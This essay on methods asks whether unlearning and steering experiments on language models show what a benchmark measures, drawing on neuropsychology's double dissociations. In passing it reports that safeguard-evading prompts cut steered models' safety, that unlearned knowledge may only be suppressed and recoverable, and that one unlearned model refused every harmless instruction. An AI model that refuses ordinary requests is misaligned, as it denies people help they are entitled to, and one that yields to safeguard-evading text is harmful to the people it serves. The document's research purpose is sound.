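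Bates and colleagues recommend much the same for brain injuries. They argue that researchers can't learn how two tests relate from healthy people who score near 100% on both, and need a large group of patients with varied impairments. They used data from 204 patients tested for language problems and 146 tested for neglect, a failure to notice one side of space. They found that ignoring the correlation between tests could miss many dissociated patients, particularly when the correlation was high. A patient with near-average scores on two closely correlated tests can be more unusual than one who scores very badly on both.

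Hospitals have to wait for such patients, but a team can make as many damaged copies of a language model as its budget allows. A rank test at the 0.05 level would need at least 19 copies, and their control scores should cover the range that the biology copies reach. The ten ablations in the Benchmark Profiling matrix already provide ten points for each pair of benchmarks, but they all did about the same amount of damage, so they would show only a short part of each curve.

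## Whether a selective drop shows that the intended ability was changed

Suppose a team has matched the general damage across its copies, and the biology copy still scores 9 points lower on the exam than the history copies do. General damage can't explain the gap, but lost biology knowledge may not explain all of it either. Unlearning can also do narrow damage, which affects biology questions and little else. If n stands for the points lost that way, the team has measured:

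excess drop = s_tj + n_tj

All four designs count n as part of the specific effect. To separate n from that effect, the team mostly needs new kinds of questions rather than more control copies.

| Rival explanation | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Topic vocabulary | The copy stumbles over words such as "ribosome" in any task | Questions that use biology words but need no biology |
| Answer format | The copy no longer answers with a single letter | Fresh biology questions in another format |
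| Refusal or garbling on the topic | The copy declines any question that mentions a virus | Counts of refusals and unreadable answers, and the probabilities of the answer options |
| Damage to a related subject | The copy has lost chemistry that some biology questions need | Tests of chemistry and medicine |
| Suppression | The copy still stores the biology but can't use it | Brief retraining |

### Fresh questions in another format

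A manipulation check should test the same knowledge as the exam in a format that shares little else with it. If the exam offers four options, the check could use short written answers. A copy of the model that has only stopped answering with a letter will then fail the exam and pass the check.

Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) report an extreme case of format damage in *Beyond forgetting*. They made Mistral-7B unlearn hazardous biology and cybersecurity, then asked it whether sentences from film reviews were positive or negative. The original model labelled 89.8% of the positive sentences correctly, and one unlearned copy only 6.1%. But 93.2% of that copy's answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". About 90% of its valid answers were correct, the same as for the original model.

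The 90% is a rough figure because it is based on only about 30 valid answers, and the copy may have answered just the easy questions. Still, the copy had probably kept much of its ability to judge sentiment, though the raw score would have suggested that nearly all of that ability was lost.

The check can mislead if it combines several outcomes in one number. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* describes an experiment on social bias that used steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs, without changing its weights. Steering suppressed stereotypical outputs, as intended, in models that had not been fine-tuned, but in fine-tuned models it mainly suppressed unrelated outputs. Aggregate scores hid this difference. A biology check should therefore report correct, wrong, refused and unreadable answers separately.

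### Topic words without the topic's demands

If the copy fails both the exam and the written check, answer format is an unlikely cause, but vocabulary remains a possible one because both tests use biology words. The team can separate words from knowledge with four kinds of question:

| | Needs biology knowledge | Needs no biology knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Technical words | What do ribosomes make? | A cell has 40 ribosomes and loses 12. How many are left? |
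| Everyday words | Why do children resemble both parents? | A shelf has 40 books and loses 12. How many are left? |

Trouble with the vocabulary lowers scores in the first row, and lost knowledge lowers them in the first column. If the copy still counts ribosomes as accurately as books, trouble with the vocabulary alone can't explain its poor exam score.

This control matters most for methods like RMU, whose training depends on the text and not on what a question requires. Such training could easily disrupt any task that contains biology words. This may be why Circuit Breaking hurt models in O'Brien and colleagues' tests even when the prompt supplied the answer.

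### Side effects that depend on the unlearning method

Dang and colleagues were mainly studying how unlearning can change behaviour that has nothing to do with the forgotten subject. RMU and similar methods push the model's activity on unwanted texts towards a target vector, usually a random one. Their additive version trains the model so that, on those texts:

new activity = original activity + c × v

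Here v is a vector of length 1 and c sets the size of the push. A second training term keeps activity on Wikipedia text unchanged.

They replaced the random vector with one that tracked a concept, such as truthfulness or positive sentiment. They found this vector by training a simple classifier to tell apart the model's activity on two contrasting sets of prompts. All figures in the table are percentages.

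| Model and side test | Original | Random vector | Concept vector | MMLU, random | MMLU, concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, accuracy on TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 55.0 | 55.9 | 62.3 | 55.9 | 54.9 |
| Mistral-7B, negative sentences labelled negative | 95.3 | 93.9 | 55.4 | 55.9 | 54.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusals of harmless instructions | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Zephyr-7B, capitals named without an instruction | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 54.9 | 54.8 |

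In each row, the two unlearned copies score within 1.4 points of each other on MMLU and within 3 points on WMDP. A team that matched copies on MMLU would call them equally damaged, although one Llama copy refused every harmless instruction in the test and the other refused about one in twenty. MMLU scores may not reflect this difference because evaluators often compare the probabilities a model gives to the answer options, and a model can favor the right option even if it would refuse in words.

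The last row comes from an experiment on in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from the prompt. The prompt gave a country and the word "Label" but didn't tell the model to name the capital. With that instruction included, the original Zephyr model scored 91.5%. Unlearning with a vector for the instruction made up for much of its absence from the prompt.

Dang and colleagues' figures show that the instruction vectors affected unrelated tasks, although the paper says they did not. The vector for naming a person's language reduced Zephyr's score on capitals from 24.6% to 0.7%. Random vectors had side effects too, raising Mistral's score on antonyms from 1.2% to 14.6%. Narrow side effects can therefore hide a specific effect or be mistaken for one.

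These changes in behaviour don't seem to come from the forgetting. When the researchers added the truthfulness vector to the original model as it ran, without any unlearning, truthfulness also changed, but the model did not selectively lose the unwanted knowledge.

Like a random change to the weights, a random target vector is unlikely to line up with any given direction. The researchers prove that, in d dimensions, the cosine of its angle with a given concept vector lies within ±ε with probability at least:

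1 − 2 exp(−(d − 1)ε² / 2)

This gives about 98.8% for Mistral's 4,096 dimensions and ε = 0.05. But the guarantee covers one concept at a time, and a vector can disrupt a model without matching any concept. For example, the copy with 93.2% invalid answers had a random target vector.

The biology team should use the same target vector for the biology and history copies, so that comparing them cancels most of the vector's side effects. It should then repeat the comparison with several other vectors. The team still has to count refusals on the exam separately.

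### Damage to neighbouring subjects

Some exam questions may need chemistry or medicine as well as biology. If unlearning damages the model's knowledge of those other subjects, its exam score can fall even where its biology knowledge is intact. Zhu and colleagues' results for a Mistral model show how much the damage to a related subject can vary between methods. Each method below reduced the WMDP cybersecurity score to about the 25% expected from guessing. RR is the rerouting technique behind Circuit Breaking, and the last column covers part of MMLU.

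| Method and unlearning texts | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU | Computer security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 41.5 | 59.6 | 66.0 |
| RMU, expert-chosen texts | 24.4 | 59.7 | 64.3 |
| ELM, expert-chosen texts | 26.5 | 55.7 | 43.0 |
| RR, synthetic textbook | 23.9 | 57.4 | 33.7 |

With RMU, the model kept nearly all its general knowledge of computer security, so damage to that subject can't explain the drop in its WMDP score. With RR, its computer security score fell 32 points, but its overall MMLU score fell only about 2, because computer security is just one of MMLU's 57 subjects. The computer security test has only 100 questions, but the gap of about 30 points between the methods is far too large to be explained by the small sample.

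Whether such a loss counts as damage depends on what WMDP is meant to measure. If it is meant to measure knowledge of cyberattacks in particular, general computer security is a related ability that the intervention should leave intact. If it is meant to measure computer security as a whole, scores on a general computer security test should fall, and that test serves as a manipulation check. The team has to choose between these definitions before it sees the results, because otherwise it can read either outcome as a success.

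If unlearning biology in one copy of the model also lowers its score in a related subject, such as chemistry, the team can make another copy unlearn only chemistry until its chemistry score is as low as the first copy's. If the second copy keeps most of its biology exam score, lost chemistry is probably not the main reason the first copy's biology score dropped.

### Uneven loss within one subject

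A construct can also weaken unevenly. Lang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Value Metrics*, studied this with cognitive diagnosis, a method from education that estimates how well a student has mastered each concept in a subject. Here the "students" were language models at successive stages of unlearning. The estimates come from fitting a formula to their answers:

probability of a correct answer = σ(f((θ − β) ⊙ Q))

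For each concept, θ is the model's mastery and β is the difficulty of the question. Q contains a 1 for each concept the question needs and a 0 for the rest, so only the relevant concepts count. The function f combines these terms, and σ turns the result into a probability.

GPT-4o wrote about 26,000 easy and 8,000 hard questions on 13 areas of cyberattack, and seven doctoral students reviewed them. Lang and colleagues then tested eight unlearning methods on Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. NPO combined with further training on the material to be kept reduced Llama's performance fairly evenly across all the areas. Gradient ascent with the same addition reduced it much more in some areas than others, particularly in "command and control", the techniques attackers use to direct machines they have broken into.

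Average mastery correlated with ordinary accuracy at 0.93, so the average adds little to a plain test score. The reported p-value of 0.03 suggests that this correlation was computed from only about five data points. The method is useful for its separate estimates for each concept.

The average score on a manipulation check is less informative when the loss is uneven. If unlearning removes most of a model's genetics knowledge but little of its ecology knowledge, a check with equal numbers of questions on both will show a moderate loss, even though the model's score will fall sharply on a genetics exam and hardly at all on an ecology exam.

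The team can also check which exam questions the copy newly gets wrong. If lost knowledge caused the drop, these should mostly be about genetics, whereas a general failure to answer with a letter would affect ecology questions just as often. This comparison uses one copy and one exam, so it needs no extra training. It doesn't rule out a vocabulary problem, since unlearning may also disrupt the model's handling of genetics terms more than ecology terms.

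### Control questions in unfamiliar conditions

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of specificity. An intervention has general specificity if it preserves fluency and unrelated abilities, control specificity if it preserves abilities closely related to the target, and robust specificity if it also preserves those related abilities in unfamiliar conditions.

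They studied steering, not unlearning, and tested five methods on four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. One aim was to stop models from refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. The related ability was refusing harmful requests.

General specificity was mostly good. Only one combination of method and model showed a statistically significant loss of fluency or of accuracy on MMLU or GSM8K. Control specificity was also fairly good, as safety scores on plainly harmful requests changed by −10 to +5 points. But when the same requests included text designed to get around the models' safeguards, safety fell in all 20 combinations, usually significantly.

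The second result was partly a product of the design, because Goyal and Daumé used the related ability to shape the intervention. They chose the steering strength that gave the widest gap between compliance with harmless and with harmful requests, and their main results use training examples that teach the model to keep refusing harmful ones. They did not use the third test to choose the strength, so it is a fairer test of side effects.

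They found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on a supplied passage over what the models had learned in training. The models still answered well without a passage, but irrelevant passages led them to wrong answers more often. This matters when comparing open-book and closed-book questions, because an intervention could change how much a model relies on a passage without changing what it has learned.

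A biology team could follow the same order, testing first on a broad exam, then on chemistry and medicine questions, and then on those same questions with unusual wording or a distracting passage. The team should not use the last set to choose the dose or training settings.

### Suppressed and removed knowledge

Even if only biology knowledge has changed, the model may still store it. Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may only mask knowledge by diverting the activity that normally leads to it, without erasing anything from the weights.

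This distinction matters a lot for safety, because someone could later recover masked knowledge. It matters less for a claim about an exam. If the copy can't use its biology knowledge in any format, a lower exam score is still evidence that the exam requires usable biology knowledge. A problem arises if something in the exam, such as its vocabulary or layout, triggers the suppression and the copy can still use the knowledge elsewhere.

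Brief retraining can help to tell these cases apart:

1. The team divides biology facts into two sets and retrains the copy for a few steps on the first set only.
2. It tests the copy on the second set. If those answers return, the copy had probably kept the facts, since the retraining didn't teach them.
3. After every few steps, it gives the copy both the exam and the manipulation check.
4. It retrains a history copy on the same texts, because retraining also repairs general damage and may teach some new biology.

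If the exam depends on biology knowledge, the 9-point gap between the two copies should close as the biology copy's score on the check recovers. When that copy has regained two thirds of what it lost on the check, the gap should be roughly 3 points. If the score recovers and the gap stays at 9 points, something other than biology knowledge probably caused the gap.

Goyal and Daumé mention a related test from 2021, in which Elazar and colleagues put an edited attribute back into a model and checked whether the model's original behaviour returned.

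Fast recovery has to be judged against a baseline. Bullinaria (2005) notes in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* that damaged neural networks often relearn quickly from the information that remains, so a fast return doesn't prove that the knowledge was intact. A model trained with Selective Gradient Masking, with its reserved weights then deleted, could show how slowly knowledge returns when little of it is left. If an unlearned copy recovers much faster under the same retraining, it probably still stores a good deal of the knowledge.

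Scores that recover together aren't conclusive either. If biology words trigger a suppression and retraining removes it, scores will improve on both the exam and a check that uses the same words. The team should therefore include questions in everyday words and see whether scores on those recover at the same rate.

### Double dissociations in networks without modules

Researchers had long treated a double dissociation as strong evidence that two tasks rely on separate parts of the mind, often called modules. A more basic objection is that the pattern can also appear without separate modules, as it has in connectionist models, the small neural networks that psychologists use to imitate human abilities.

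Plaut (1995), in *Double dissociation without modularity*, examined a network that read 40 words aloud through their meanings. One set of connections led from the letters towards the meaning, and another linked the meaning to "clean-up" units, which helped complete an imperfect pattern. Removing connections from the letters mainly impaired the reading of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired the reading of concrete ones.

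Two patients had shown the same contrast. According to Bullinaria, one could read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete words, while the other could read 13% and 67%. No part of the network was dedicated to either kind of word. *Commentary on Thomas* explains that the concrete words had more features of meaning, so they benefited more from the clean-up connections and depended less on the other connections.

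Juola and Plunkett (1998), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, went further by using untargeted damage. They trained a network with 200 hidden units to form plurals and past tenses, then damaged it in 1,065 trials, each time removing a random 3% of its connections. Most trials did moderate harm to every kind of word, but some hurt regular verbs badly and largely spared irregular nouns, while others did the reverse.

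They argue that such cases are just the tails of a bell curve. The 1,065 damaged networks form more than 560,000 pairs, so it is easy to find one with a striking contrast. A hospital makes a similar selection if it writes up only its most unusual patients.

Some of this variation comes from small numbers. The undamaged network got only 20 irregular nouns right, so losing one more word lowered that score by 5%. Small numbers can't be the whole explanation, because contrasting pairs also appeared for regular nouns (2,254 words) and regular verbs (824 words).

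Bullinaria offers another explanation, that a single unit in a small network can act almost like a module. In his work with Chater, double dissociations from random damage disappeared in larger networks, where each unit contributed little to any answer. Language models have far more units, so the effects of random damage should average out better. But damage to a few outlier neurons could still produce double dissociations.

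He also found that double dissociation can arise for a reason other than small network size. Networks learn items better if they are frequent or follow a regular pattern, and those items then survive more damage. When frequent irregular items compete with rare regular ones, the relative losses depend on whether the damage removes units or connections. Biology and law facts may also differ in how often they appeared in training, so using a different kind of intervention on each could produce a double dissociation even if neither effect is specific to its subject. Using one method for both subjects is safer.

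### Why a benchmark claim doesn't need a module

A claim about what a benchmark measures is weaker than a claim that a model has separate modules for different abilities. To show that an exam measures biology knowledge, a team has to show that the score depends on that knowledge and that scores on other biology tests do too. Both can be true even if the knowledge is spread across the whole network and a law exam uses many of the same weights.

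This reply works well against Plaut's example, because the concrete words did depend more on the clean-up connections and the damage showed that. Bullinaria regards the dispute over this network as one about whether to call the two damaged places "modules".

Davies defends double dissociation more broadly, arguing that it is evidence for whichever theory explains it best and was never a logical proof of separate modules. Connectionist models add new possible explanations, but they do not make the evidence worthless. Chater is more sceptical and denies that double dissociation is a generally reliable guide to cognitive structure, but he too would judge each case on its merits.

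However, the reply doesn't tell the team which ability the exam depends on. Suppose scores depend on two shared resources, a command of scientific vocabulary (V) and the ability to follow a long argument (A):

biology drop = 0.8V + 0.2A

law drop = 0.3V + 0.7A

Here V and A are the amounts of the two resources that an intervention removes. If V is 10 and A is 2 for biology unlearning, the biology score falls by 8.4 points and the law score by 4.4. If V is 2 and A is 10 for law unlearning, the biology score falls by 3.6 points and the law score by 7.6. This clear double dissociation correctly shows that the exams depend on different things, but neither of those things is knowledge of biology or law. Only tests such as the vocabulary questions and the manipulation check can show that.

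The reply is less effective against Juola and Plunkett, whose contrasts came from random damage and needn't correspond to any named ability. The team's best defence is to predict the pattern in advance and reproduce it. If random variation gives each pair of runs a one in four chance of showing the predicted crossing, five independent pairs would all show it only about once in a thousand times. Repetition won't expose a side effect that the method produces every time, such as refusing questions about viruses, so the team would still need the other controls.
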